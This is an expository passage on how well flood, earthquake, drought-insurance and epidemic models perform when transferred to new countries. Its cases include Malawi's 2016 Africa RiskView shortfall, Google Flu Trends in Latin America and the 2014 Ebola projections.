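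The claims may also have understated the damage. Claims for 44 buildings were below €1,500 each, although the water there was about as deep as elsewhere. About a third of these claims covered only a garage or a boiler. Another 41% were for small sums, mostly for painting walls and replacing doors and windows, even where the water had been about a metre deep. Molinari and colleagues think that owners claimed only for what they could afford to repair. Italian owners could also expect little compensation and had to produce invoices, so some may have preferred to pay workmen off the books and claim nothing.

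If that is right, much of the overestimate comes from a measurement shift. Synthetic models usually assume full repair, and models from countries where owners expect generous compensation are fitted to larger recorded losses. The German model might therefore have predicted the physical damage at Lodi better than its score indicates. But nobody recorded the physical damage separately, so the test can't show how much of the error came from the claims and how much from real differences between German and Italian floods.

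For places with no loss data, Molinari and colleagues suggest running several models and trusting the result more if they agree, especially if some come from similar places. But in their own test, the nine sets of estimates were much more strongly correlated with each other than with the claims, probably because nearly all depend on the same two inputs, water depth and building size. The claims followed neither input (their correlation with depth was 0.11), so the models made similar errors.

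### Ordinary tests and tests across a border

A study of rice in Southeast Asia shows how misleading it can be to test a model on records from its own region. For *Flood damage functions for rice* (2026), Bill-Weilandt, Sairam and colleagues interviewed 584 farming households in the Lower Songkhram basin in north-east Thailand. They combined the resulting 137 loss records with 515 from earlier surveys in the Bago basin in Myanmar. Each record gives the depth and duration of the flood, the growth stage of the rice and the share of the harvest lost.

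The team scored each type of model in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, they split the records at random into ten groups, fitted the model to nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been the test set. In cross-region validation, they fitted the model to one country's records and tested it on the other's.

When records from Thailand and Myanmar were pooled, ordinary cross-validation gave an average error of 20.3 percentage points for a random forest and 26.3 for a simple depth curve. Models fitted in Thailand and tested in Myanmar were off by 27 to 29 points regardless of type, and by more than 50 points on farms with small losses. In both countries, the simplest depth curve fitted to local records was more accurate than the best model fitted in the other country.

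The Thai survey had concentrated on major floods and contained few small losses, so the models fitted to it overestimated the losses from short, shallow floods in Myanmar. The Myanmar models underestimated the losses from such floods in Thailand. Ordinary cross-validation on the Thai data could not have exposed this, because the test records lacked small losses too. Models fitted to both countries did better than the transferred ones, but their fitting data included local records, so their scores don't show how well they would do in a third country. Two regions are also too few to estimate how much accuracy models usually lose when transferred across a border. Of the 20 existing rice models that the team reviewed, only one had been tested for transfer at all. Another study they cite found that a Philippine model estimated flood losses in Thailand eight times higher than a model from Myanmar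 did.

A model's average error can be smaller in a new country simply because losses there are smaller. Wagenaar's German models had a smaller average error in the Netherlands than in Germany because Dutch houses had lost less. If a model is always wrong by half the true loss, its error is 10 percentage points on a house that lost 20% and 2 points on one that lost 4%. Relative to the size of the losses, the German models' errors were smaller in Germany in three of four comparisons.

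### More variables and local adaptation

Adding inputs helped in some of these tests but not in others. For rice, the models that used duration and growth stage generally transferred better than the depth curve, which lost the most accuracy. In the Austrian test, accounting for contaminated floodwater brought the estimates from the full German sample closer to the recorded loss, but with average house values none of them came close enough to pass. At Lodi, the three-input German model gave an estimate about twice that of the Dutch depth curve, which was already too high.

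The difference seems to be whether the two countries record the inputs in the same way. The surveys in Thailand and Myanmar asked about the same things in comparable terms. The French model used at Lodi distinguishes single-storey from multi-storey houses, while the Italian register distinguishes detached from semi-detached houses, so the team had to translate one into the other. The team used default values for those of INSYDE's 23 inputs that nobody had recorded. Each translation or default adds error, which can cancel out the benefit of the extra input. Wagenaar's team had to make similar adjustments because the German interviews recorded water speed as a score while the Dutch data gave it in metres per second, and the Dutch records contained nothing on owners' precautions.

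Some model inputs are proxies for others, and these transfer poorly between countries. Bill-Weilandt and colleagues note that most models of flood damage to crops use the time of year to represent the plant's growth stage. A July flood may drown seedlings in one country and reach a nearly ripe crop in another. A model moved between the two will run without warning that the date now corresponds to a different growth stage.

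A few hundred local records can reduce some of these errors. When Wagenaar's team added 350 records from the target country to each model's original 350, nearly all the scores improved, and the Dutch models gained far more than the German ones. The Bayesian network fitted to German data hardly improved for Dutch building damage, probably because the German records already covered most of what the Dutch ones could add. The random forests benefited more than the networks because refitting a forest grows new trees, while updating a network changes the probabilities in its tables but not the links between its variables.

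If there are no local loss records, the modeller can still change the parts of a synthetic model that describe the houses. Scorzini, Dewals and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for this in *INSYDE-BE*, which adapts INSYDE to Wallonia in southern Belgium. The modeller first identifies the region's typical floods and homes, then revises the damage functions to match. For the invented house above, this could mean changing the price of plaster, or leaving plaster out because local walls are bare brick. An empirical curve can't be adjusted this way, since the fitted b of 10 in the earlier example combines plaster, doors and everything else in one number.

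This kind of adaptation corrects only the differences the modeller knows about. INSYDE was designed for Italian houses, yet it overestimated the Lodi claims by 69%, and better data on Italian doors would not have explained why owners claimed for so few doors.

### Earthquake deaths

Earthquake models borrow in a similar way, but with deaths as the outcome. The US Geological Survey's PAGER system (Prompt Assessment of Global Earthquakes for Response) estimates deaths and economic losses, usually within half an hour of a major earthquake anywhere in the world. It combines a map of the shaking with a map of population to count the people exposed at each level of intensity. It then multiplies each count by a fatality rate and adds up the results. Kishor Jaiswal and David Wald, who published the method in 2010, describe the rate with a curve that has two parameters:

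fatality rate at intensity S = Φ(ln(S ÷ θ) ÷ β)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter θ is the intensity at which half of the exposed people would die, and β controls how quickly the rate rises towards that point. For a country with enough deadly earthquakes on record, Jaiswal and Wald chose the two values that best reproduced the deaths recorded between 1973 and 2007. For other countries, they pooled records across countries that they expected to be similarly vulnerable, judging by their buildings and social and economic conditions.

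Suppose an earthquake exposes 100,000 people to intensity 9 and 400,000 to intensity 8. If the country's group has fatality rates of 3% and 0.3% at these levels, the estimate is 3,000 + 1,200 = 4,200 deaths. If the analyst had placed the country in a group with stronger buildings and rates of 0.15% and 0.01%, the estimate would be 150 + 40 = 190 deaths. PAGER issues a red alert from 1,000 estimated deaths and an orange one from 100, so the choice of group would change the alert from red to orange.

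The fit to past earthquakes measures how well a curve reproduces deaths that helped to determine it, mostly in countries with long records, so it does not test this choice. A fair test would hold out a country's records and have the analyst assign the country to a group without them. Even that would cover only countries that have had deadly earthquakes, and the borrowed rates matter most in those that have had few or none in living memory. PAGER allows for some of the uncertainty by giving probabilities for wide bands, such as 100 to 1,000 deaths and 1,000 to 10,000. In the invented example, the two groups lead to estimates in different bands.

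## The drought insurance model that missed Malawi's 2016 food crisis

Africa RiskView is a program that estimates the cost of a drought. It belongs to African Risk Capacity, an agency that the African Union set up in 2012, whose insurance company sells drought policies to governments. Many countries use the same program, and experts in each country choose its settings. In 2016 the program estimated that drought had affected about 20,600 people in Malawi, while a field assessment found 6.5 million people in need of food.

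### From rainfall to a payout

African Risk Capacity's *Africa RiskView End of Season Report*, a review of Malawi's 2020/21 season, describes the calculation in four steps.

1. Rainfall. Satellites provide an estimate of the rain in each ten-day period.
2. Drought. The program calculates how much of its water need the main crop received over the season. This percentage is the Water Requirements Satisfaction Index. A district counts as being in drought if its index falls below a benchmark, such as the median of recent seasons.
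3. People affected. Each area has a vulnerability profile, which converts the size of the shortfall into a number of people.
4. Cost. The program multiplies that number by the cost of helping one person, which is $42 in Malawi.

Malawi's policy for 2015/16 paid out only if the modelled cost exceeded $58.58 million, equivalent to about 1.39 million people. Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, calculated that the insurer would cover about 27% of the excess, up to $30 million:

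payout = 0.27 × (people affected × $42 − $58.58 million)

Before a government buys a policy, a working group of its officials and experts customises the program with the insurer's help. They choose the satellite dataset that best matches local rain gauges, then set the crop, the number of days it takes to ripen, the sowing dates, the amount of water the soil holds, the benchmark and the vulnerability profiles.

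Malawi's officials told Reeves that they could choose from three satellite datasets but would have preferred to use rain gauges. They also asked for separate cover for each region. An earlier drought contract based on a national average had never paid out despite droughts, because good rain elsewhere always kept the average up. African Risk Capacity says that regional cover came up but that the two sides did not discuss it thoroughly.

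### The 2015/16 season

Malawi's government paid a $4.7 million premium for drought insurance in 2015. Floods and drought had already damaged that year's harvest, and 2.8 million people were short of food before the next harvest. A record El Niño then brought severe drought to almost every district.

In April 2016 the president declared a state of emergency. In May the Malawi Vulnerability Assessment Committee, which brings together the government, UN agencies and aid groups, estimated that 6.5 million people would need food assistance over the coming year. It later raised the figure to 6.7 million. The committee found shortages in 24 of the country's 28 districts, with the worst in the south. Africa RiskView's estimate was 20,594 people, all in two central districts, Lilongwe and Dedza. Helping them would cost less than $0.9 million, under 2% of the amount needed to trigger a payout.

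The government disputed the result and asked for a reassessment, according to Artemis' trade-press report *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi*. By July it had estimated that the relief effort would cost $395 million and was still $304 million short. A senior official told Reeves that the insurer's staff had refused a review, so the government took its case to the board. African Risk Capacity denied any negotiation but confirmed that it had no set process for reviewing a payout decision.

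After its first check, the insurer, African Risk Capacity (2016), reported that the model had "performed as expected given its parameters" and that the satellite data matched Malawi's rain gauges. Its staff and researchers from the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources then surveyed households and learned that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model was set for 120 to 140 days. According to Reeves, the faster varieties made up 60% of the maize planted.

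With the new setting, the estimate rose to about 2 million people. On 14 November 2016 the insurer announced a payout of about $8.1 million, roughly 2% of the estimated cost of relief. The money arrived in January 2017. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and start distributing food by August.

### Why the maize variety changed the answer

The number of days to ripening determines which weeks of rain the program counts and how much water the crop needs in each. In an invented district, 50 mm of rain falls in every ten-day period except the fourth and fifth, which are completely dry. Maize needs 20 mm per period when it is young or nearly ripe and 50 mm in between. For 90-day maize, the thirsty stage is periods four to six. For 130-day maize it is periods six to nine, after the rain has returned. Leaving out water stored in the soil gives these results:

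| | 90-day maize | 130-day maize |
|---|---|---|
| Water needed over the season | 270 mm | 380 mm |
| Water needed during the dry spell | 100 mm | 40 mm |
| Share of need met (the index) | 63% | 89% |

If the benchmark is 80% for both varieties, a program set to 130-day maize counts nobody in this district as affected, even if every farmer there grows the 90-day kind. A program set to 90-day maize finds a large shortfall and counts people as affected. When changing that one setting moves many whole districts across the threshold, the national total can rise a hundredfold, as it did in Malawi. The insurance policy then applies its own threshold to that total.

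A spokesperson for the insurer told Climate Home News that long-cycle maize survived the drought while short-cycle maize failed (*G7-backed insurance 'too little, too late' for Malawi drought, report finds*). The program had been modelling long-cycle maize, which most farmers no longer grew. The same rain now led to a worse harvest, and comparing satellite data with rain gauges could not reveal this relationship shift.

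The outdated setting came from Malawi's own past. In an interim analysis that Reeves cites, the insurer suggested that the working group might have focused on reproducing the outcomes of past droughts rather than on what farmers were currently planting. If farming changes after a model is fitted, the model can fit its own country as poorly as one borrowed from another.

### How far the settings can move the estimate

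African Risk Capacity asked the World Bank's disaster risk financing programme to review its drought model, Africa RiskView. In a five-day study between November 2016 and January 2017, Bavandi changed Malawi's settings one at a time and then in combination, and recalculated the cost of each season since 1984 (*Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis Framework & Application to Africa RiskView*, 2017).

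Among the plausible changes, the length of the maize cycle mattered most in years with large losses. The average modelled cost in those years was $78 million, and a single plausible change could lower the estimate for a bad year by as much as $115 million. When Bavandi combined several changes, about two thirds of the results for large-loss years were within $50 million of the original estimate. Malawi's policy would have paid about $5 million for a modelled cost of $78 million, nothing if the cost were $50 million lower, and about $19 million if it were $50 million higher.

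Most changes to the settings lowered the estimated loss. The shorter maize cycle that raised the estimate for 2015/16 may therefore lower it in another drought, depending on when the rain fails.

Bavandi tested how much the program's results vary with its inputs (precision), but not how close they come to actual losses (accuracy). The study supports the claim that the maize setting could have caused an error of this size, but it can't show whether the corrected estimate was right.

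### One wrong input or a defective model

African Risk Capacity concluded that the program's engine was "a robust modelling platform" and that the mistake was in the data entered for Malawi. Once the data were corrected, it judged that the result reasonably reflected conditions on the ground. Reeves argues that the model, the data and the process were all defective.

Some of the best evidence for Reeves's view comes from a closed-door presentation in which the insurer listed other weaknesses. The program assumed that maize would start growing after one ten-day period with 20 mm of rain, even if a dry spell followed immediately. It did not account for the unusual heat, which made crops use more water. The benchmark was the median of just five seasons, most of them drier than the long-run average, so only two districts appeared to be in drought. The presenters suggested that such errors usually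 cancel out, but that in Malawi they had all been in the same direction.

Reeves also points to effects that the program left out. Poor harvests raise food prices, which hurts everyone who buys food, including many farmers. Families who had sold their animals or used up their stores after the bad harvest of 2015 had less to fall back on in 2016.

Even the corrected estimate was less than a third of the 6.7 million people in the field assessment. Some of this gap is deliberate, because the program is meant to isolate the effect of the current season's drought, while the committee counted everyone in need for any reason. Nobody measured how many people were hungry because of that season's drought alone, so the size of the error is unknown.

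Both parties had an interest in the outcome. The insurer had policies to sell, and Reeves was arguing against drought insurance in general, in favour of spending on farming and social protection. But the insurer's own list makes it hard to accept that only one input was wrong. The criticism of the process is also well supported. Some interviewees for e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), which the UK government commissioned, called the software a "black box", and many thought the insurer had handled Malawi's case badly.

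### What a correction after the loss can prove

The insurer already knew that the estimate was far too low when it looked for the error. A program with many adjustable settings will often give the expected answer if its users try changing enough of them. Suppose ten settings are open to question, and changing each one has an independent 20% chance of lifting the estimate above the payout threshold. The chance that at least one change does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, even if none of the ten caused the original error.

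The maize correction is supported by household interviews in which researchers asked what people had planted, and the answers did not depend on how many people were hungry. However, when the insurer changed the maize variety in an earlier analysis, the estimate rose but stayed below the payout threshold. It crossed the threshold only with the university's more detailed information. The announced correction did not cover the other weaknesses the insurer had listed.

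The 2014/15 season gives a rough check. The insurer calculated that the policy would have paid $15.6 million for that season if Malawi had bought it a year earlier. The field assessment afterward found 2.8 million people in need. A year later it found 6.7 million, but the payout under the corrected model was only about half of the $15.6 million. Part of this mismatch may arise because the two estimates have different purposes, since some of the hunger in 2016 was left over from the year before.

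A fairer test would fix the new settings in advance and apply them to seasons not used to choose them. Corrections that follow complaints also tend to make payouts more likely, because a government has good reason to contest a missing payout and little reason to report an unnecessary one.

### Basis risk

The kind of mismatch that hurt Malawi is called basis risk, the risk that the index used to settle a claim differs from the losses on the ground. Parametric insurance carries this risk because it pays according to a measurement or model instead of an inspection of the damage. Skipping the inspection should make payment faster, but a country can suffer a disaster and receive nothing, or receive money after a season with little loss.

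Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber (2020), in *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling*, compared Africa RiskView's modelled costs with the recorded costs of responding to past droughts. The two correlated reasonably well in Burkina Faso, Senegal, Zimbabwe and Kenya's rangelands. In many other places the correlation was low or very uncertain, and Ghana had a recorded cost for only one year. Kramer and colleagues caution that the shortage of records makes the model hard to judge, so a weak correlation does not prove its estimates wrong.

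African Risk Capacity had to pay Malawi from its own reserves. It passes much of its risk on to reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, but the reinsurance contracts still used the original maize setting, under which no payout was due. An insurer can't often cover payouts this way, which limits how far goodwill payments can make up for a poor model.

### New settings and after-season checks

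Malawi and Kenya did not renew their policies for 2016/17. Malawi later returned, and by 2020/21 its model settings had changed considerably. The program now modelled both 100-day and 120-day maize and compared each season with the median of the previous ten seasons. It treated sowing as successful only if the first 20 mm of rain was followed by at least 5 mm in each of the next two ten-day periods.

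African Risk Capacity reviews the program's performance in each country at the end of an insured season and compares the results with outside sources. It does this even when no payout is due, so the reviews can catch errors that nobody has complained about. However, the insurer is reviewing its own program, and the comparison depends on the quality of the outside evidence.

In 2020/21, rainfall was well above normal, and the program estimated that drought had affected about 80,000 people, too few for a payout. The low total was plausible, since FEWS NET expected a harvest 42% above the five-year average. But the program placed all the affected people in two districts, Chitipa and Nkhotakota, while FEWS NET expected the main problems in Nsanje and Chikwawa, in the far south. The insurer's review describes the two sources as agreeing and does not discuss this difference. It also relies on forecasts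 made around harvest time, not on a later count of people short of food.

### How the model did in later droughts

After the poor 2021/22 season, Malawi received $14.2 million 38 days after the season ended, far sooner than in 2016. *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024) examines 16 drought payouts made between 2020 and 2023 and lists four of them, in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania and Niger, as basis-risk incidents. The median time from the end of the season to payment was 116 days, or 68 days excluding the countries that had such incidents. The evaluation covers only payouts, so its figures leave out any drought for which a country received nothing.

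*Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Hillier, Ward and colleagues, 2022) found that concerns about basis risk and the difficulty of customising the program were reducing demand for insurance. It recommended a fundamental outside review of the drought model, and Ward and colleagues repeated the recommendation in 2024.

The El Niño of 2023/24 was a closer parallel to 2016. By April 2024 the insurer was already projecting payouts for Malawi, Zambia, Zimbabwe and Mozambique (Insurance Journal, 2024). Malawi received $11.2 million in August, according to ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought*. Zimbabwe's government received $16.8 million, according to ReliefWeb's *The ARC Group makes a total of $32 million USD climate insurance*. The program therefore recognised this drought without a dispute like the one in 2016. However,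 this drought was severe across the region, so it should have been easier to detect than one that ruins only one type of maize. A payout also shows only that the modelled cost passed the threshold, and the model's estimate of the number of people in need could still be far from the true number.

The model's settings may already be going out of date again. *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* (Poole, Anand and colleagues, 2024) studies a new policy for Malawi and Zambia that uses Africa RiskView to pay out when drought is forecast, before the harvest fails. The policy paid nothing in its first year. One interviewee said that planting had moved later in some regions and farmers sometimes had to wait until December for the rains. Poole and colleagues ask whether the crop-water index can represent both past and current droughts.

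The insurer still makes payouts, including $5.5 million for drought in Somalia, reported in May 2026 (Musselwhite, 2026, *Somalia secures $5.5m drought parametric payout from ARC*). The 2026 El Niño has not yet tested the model in Malawi. The maize season there runs from mid-November to early May, so the program's end-of-season estimate cannot be ready before May 2027.

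## Epidemic models used in new countries

The maize setting in Malawi's drought model went out of date over several years, but in an epidemic the relationship a model depends on can change within weeks, as people hear about the disease and start avoiding the sick, burying the dead differently or searching for it online. Two kinds of epidemic model have documented results in new countries. One estimates the amount of illness from other signals, mainly web searches, and the other simulates how a disease spreads from person to person.

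### Estimating flu from web searches

Google ran Google Flu Trends, a model based on search counts, from 2008 to 2015. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor's visits that involve flu-like illness with a delay of one to two weeks, while Google can count searches within a day. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how the model was built.

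1. They took the 50 million most common queries in the US and worked out what share of each week's searches each one made up, from 2003 to 2008.
2. They tested every query on its own to see how closely it followed the CDC's figures in nine US regions.
3. They ranked the queries and added them together from the top. Accuracy on weeks left out of the fitting was best with 45 queries.
4. They fitted one formula to all nine regions together:

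logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q)

P is the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries. The logit of a share x is ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), which turns a number between 0 and 1 into one that can take any value.

Over 42 later weeks not used to fit the model, Google Flu Trends' estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But all the tests were in the US, and the method chose search queries only because their volume rose and fell with American flu seasons. "High school basketball" was among the top 100 queries, and the model excluded it only by stopping at the top 45. Even a query about coughs can follow winter rather than flu. The political scientist David Lazer called the model "part flu detector, and part winter detector" in Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*.

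Even in the US, the model missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which started outside the usual season, and in 2012–13 it estimated about twice as much flu as the CDC recorded. Ginsberg's team had warned that worry among healthy people could inflate the estimates. Lazer also blamed Google's related-search suggestions, which could increase flu queries without any increase in flu.

### The same model in eight Latin American countries

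*Evaluating Google Flu Trends in Latin America* (Pollett, Boscardin and colleagues, 2017) compared Google's flu estimates for eight countries from 2011 to 2014 with the weekly share of laboratory samples that tested positive for flu in FluNet, WHO's flu database. The correlation ranged from 0.91 in Mexico to −0.53 in Paraguay, where the estimates tended to fall when flu rose. The other countries, from highest to lowest correlation, were Uruguay, Argentina, Chile, Brazil, Peru and Bolivia.

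The estimates generally did best in temperate countries, where flu comes at a regular time of year, and worst in the tropics. *Unified climate factors predict influenza outbreak seasonality across tropical and temperate regions* shows that flu is concentrated in winter in the US, Canada and Argentina, lasts for much of the year in Nicaragua and Colombia, and has two peaks in Costa Rica. A model that only detects winter can therefore seem to detect flu in Buenos Aires, but not in a place where flu follows another calendar. Pollett and colleagues found signs that much of the agreement came from the yearly cycle and not from flu itself.

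Climate can't be the whole explanation, since Mexico lies partly in the tropics and ranked first. The laboratory records also varied in quality. Mexico, Brazil and Peru reported to FluNet every week, while Uruguay's record had many gaps, which can make a good estimate look bad.

A model's estimates can correlate closely with surveillance data and still get the size of an outbreak wrong. When Orellano, Reynoso and colleagues checked the tool against Argentina's clinical surveillance for 2013, the correlation was 0.943, but the tool overestimated the peak nearly twofold. A health ministry could have used it to time a vaccination campaign, but not to decide how many hospital beds to prepare.

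Local weather data improved flu forecasts more than Google's estimates did. In *Forecasting a Moving Target*, Chakraborty, Khadivi and colleagues used several sources of data to forecast flu counts two weeks ahead in 15 Latin American countries during 2013. In the six countries that Google Flu Trends covered, dropping it from the combined forecast lowered the average accuracy score by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 4, while dropping the weather data lowered it by 0.36.

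### A model that refits itself every week

*Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* (Clemente, Lu and Santillana, 2019) applied a method called ARGO (AutoRegression with Google search) to the same eight countries. Every week, ARGO refits a linear model for each country using the latest 104 weeks of data. The inputs are the country's recent and seasonal flu counts and its searches for Spanish or Portuguese terms that had tracked flu there in the past. The fitting procedure shrinks the weights of inputs that add little, so a search term that stops tracking flu soon loses its influence.

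The team compared ARGO with an autoregressive baseline, which predicts each week's count from the previous 52 weeks of counts and uses no search data. They checked both against the number of samples that laboratories processed each week. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) from 2012 to 2016 for the four countries where search data helped most.

| | Past counts only | Past counts and searches | Reduction in error |
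|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 155 | 104 | 33% |
| Mexico | 243 | 184 | 24% |
| Peru | 48 | 40 | 16% |
| Chile | 131 | 119 | 9% |

Searches helped less in Argentina and Paraguay and not at all in Uruguay or Bolivia. ARGO followed the ground truth more closely than Google Flu Trends in every country, but most of its skill came from the past counts. In Brazil, the baseline without searches already had a correlation of 0.891, and adding searches raised it to 0.957. Both models often placed epidemic peaks after the true week. ARGO did so for 24 of 39 peaks and the baseline for 30.

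ARGO needs official flu counts at three stages. The team used them to choose the search terms, the model uses them every week to set its weights, and the most recent counts are also inputs. The method gives a health ministry an estimate at least a week before the official one. A country without regular flu surveillance can't use it, and in Uruguay, missing weeks of data reduced its accuracy.

The results may also somewhat overstate how accurate the model would be in real time, when a ministry has to work with preliminary counts. Chakraborty and colleagues found that officials in the region often revised these counts for weeks. Clemente and colleagues used the number of samples laboratories processed as ground truth because it rises when more people suspect they have flu, and those people also search for it. This measure suits a clinic that needs to know how many patients will arrive, but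 matching it does not show that the model can tell flu from widespread worry or another respiratory virus.

A model can also match national data well and still fail in some regions. Google had a similar tool for dengue, a mosquito-borne virus. *Evaluation of Internet-Based Dengue Query Data* compares it with Mexico's reported cases from 2003 to 2011 and finds a national correlation of 0.91. Within states, the tool explained from 1% of the variation in reported cases in Baja California to 88% in Chiapas. It also produced an index for the capital district, where officials reported no dengue cases in those nine years.

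Search data can still be useful where official data are good. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (2019) finds strong evidence for including search-based estimates in US flu forecasting systems. These estimates could help most in countries with the least surveillance, where they are also hardest to check.

### How a transmission model works

A transmission model needs no search data, and it can run in a country that has never had the disease. To the three groups of the simplest version, most Ebola modellers added a fourth, for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. In a population of N people, E is the size of that group, S is the number who can still catch the disease and I is the number who are infectious. For each day, the model calculates:

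new infections = β × I × S ÷ N

change in E = new infections − E ÷ L

change in I = E ÷ L − I ÷ D

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everybody could still catch the disease. L is the average number of days before an infected person becomes infectious, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. The reproduction number R is the average number of people each case infects. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, R = β × D. Cases grow if R is above 1 and decline if it is below 1.

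Modellers can usually estimate β from local case counts. L, D and the share of patients who die require detailed records of individual patients, so early in an outbreak modellers tend to borrow them from earlier outbreaks, as the first Covid-19 projections for Africa did with death rates by age. These values affect how the same case counts translate into R:

R = (1 + g × L) × (1 + g × D)

where g is the daily growth rate, or 0.693 divided by the number of days in which cases double. Suppose cases double every 20 days, so g is 0.035. If L and D are both six days, R is 1.46, and responders have to prevent a further 31% of infections to stop the growth. If L is really 9.4 days, R is 1.60 and they have to prevent 38%. With the wrong L, a control programme could reach its target and still fail to stop the epidemic.

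### The 2014 Ebola projections

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 Ebola cases. In September the CDC published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, which projected cases in the two countries. Their spreadsheet model used an average incubation period of about six days and an infectious period of six days, both from earlier outbreaks, and data on hospital stays from an outbreak in Uganda. They fitted the model to case counts up to late August and projected them forward, assuming that neither the response nor people's behaviour would change.

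| Cumulative reported cases | Projected | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 9 September 2014 | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| Sierra Leone, 13 September 2014 | 1,505 | 1,620 |
| Both countries, 20 January 2015 | 550,000 | under 28,610 |

The last figure in the table is the total for Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone over the whole epidemic, from *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017). The projection for January was therefore at least 19 times too high. The news media mostly quoted a higher figure, 1.4 million, which allowed for unreported cases.

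The September check gave little warning because it looked only 11 to 16 days ahead, less than one doubling of the combined total, while the January projection looked ahead nearly 21 weeks. Over that longer period, small differences in the growth rate produce huge differences in projected cases. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days and would reach about 6,000 by 30 September. If cases kept doubling every 20 days, there would be about 290,000 by 20 January; if they doubled every 15 days, there would be more than a million. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that limiting projections to about three months might be better.

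Other forecasters made the same kind of error. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling studies. Of the 22 models in those studies that assumed no change in the response, 18 predicted too many cases. Each additional week of lead time increased the average percentage error by 29%.

### Wrong model or successful response

The CDC's modellers could defend their projection by pointing out that the world did respond. The projection described what would happen if nothing changed, so the low number of cases can't refute it by itself. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a later review by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, describes the projection as a worst case that helped persuade officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. By March 2015, ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion. The review cites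 an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials together prevented about 9,100 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October 2014.

The borrowed periods can't explain the overestimate either. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) used an incubation period of 9.4 days, based on individual patient records, compared with six days in the CDC's model. But a modeller who fits β to the same case counts gets nearly the same growth rate with either value, and so nearly the same projection. The longer period would have changed the estimate of R and the amount of control needed.

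The correction for unreported cases also looks reasonable. The CDC's factor of 2.5 implies that officials recorded 40% of cases. For Montserrado, the county that contains Liberia's capital, *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics* puts this share at 18% in early July and 30% by mid-August. It also cites a separate estimate of 34%, with a range of 26% to 50%.

The assumption about growth is a more likely culprit. In the equations above, everybody mixes with everybody else, so early growth is exponential and stays so until many people are immune or something else changes. Chowell and colleagues found that district outbreaks mostly grew more slowly than this from the first few generations of infection. More than 70% of infections took place within families or extended families, and a virus that has already reached most of a household soon runs out of people to infect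 there. A more flexible formula allows for this:

new cases per day = r × Cᵖ

C is the number of cases so far, r is a constant, and p is between 0 and 1. If p is 1, growth is exponential. Here are two invented outbreaks, one that doubles every 20 days and one with p = 0.5:

| Day | Exponential growth | Slower growth (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 225 |
| 40 | 400 | 400 |
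| 160 | 25,600 | 2,500 |

Either curve could fit forty days of imperfect case counts. In West Africa, national totals made the curves even harder to tell apart because they combined district outbreaks that began at different times, and WHO's district-level data did not become public until November 2014.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the projections would have been too high even without the international response. Growth in Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* reports that forecasts for Liberia were too high for six weeks in a row through late September 2014. By then new treatment units had opened in Montserrado, but most of the foreign aid had not arrived. Forecasts that assumed some improvement in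 control were also too high.

The CDC's own control scenario was partly accurate. The model predicted that cases would decline rapidly once about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings with a lower risk of spreading the disease. Cases did fall quickly, but the CDC estimates that about 55% of patients in Liberia were in such settings in late September and October, and cases in the region peaked around the start of October. If both figures are right, the epidemic began to decline before the 70% threshold was reached, probably because people had also changed their behaviour in ways that the model left out. *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* was more pessimistic, and found that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to halt the epidemic.

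The response and the faulty growth assumption both contributed to the gap, but nobody can say how much each explains. Even the estimate of 9,100 prevented cases depends on a model of the epidemic without help. In Chretien and colleagues' review, models with a term that slowed future growth had 90% lower errors. Such a term improves a forecast without identifying the cause of the slowdown, which could be treatment units, fear or clustering in families.

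Letting transmission change over time worked better over short periods. Funk and colleagues produced weekly forecasts for the Western Area of Sierra Leone with a model in which the transmission rate β could drift up or down each day, so it could be adjusted to fit the latest case counts. Their estimate of R fell from 2.9 in August 2014 to 0.9 in early December and 0.3 in February. They later compared the forecasts with three simple ones, including one that assumed weekly cases would stay at their latest level. The best version of their model gave more reliable probabilities than all three, and the team could have found this out early in the outbreak. However, its forecasts were reliable only one or two weeks ahead.

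That is long enough to plan hospital beds for the next two weeks, but building a treatment centre or raising money takes months. Officials making those decisions had only the long projections, and Chowell and colleagues think the alarming ones probably triggered the strong international response. They recommend treating any early forecast beyond a few weeks as a scenario.

### Cholera in Haiti and Yemen

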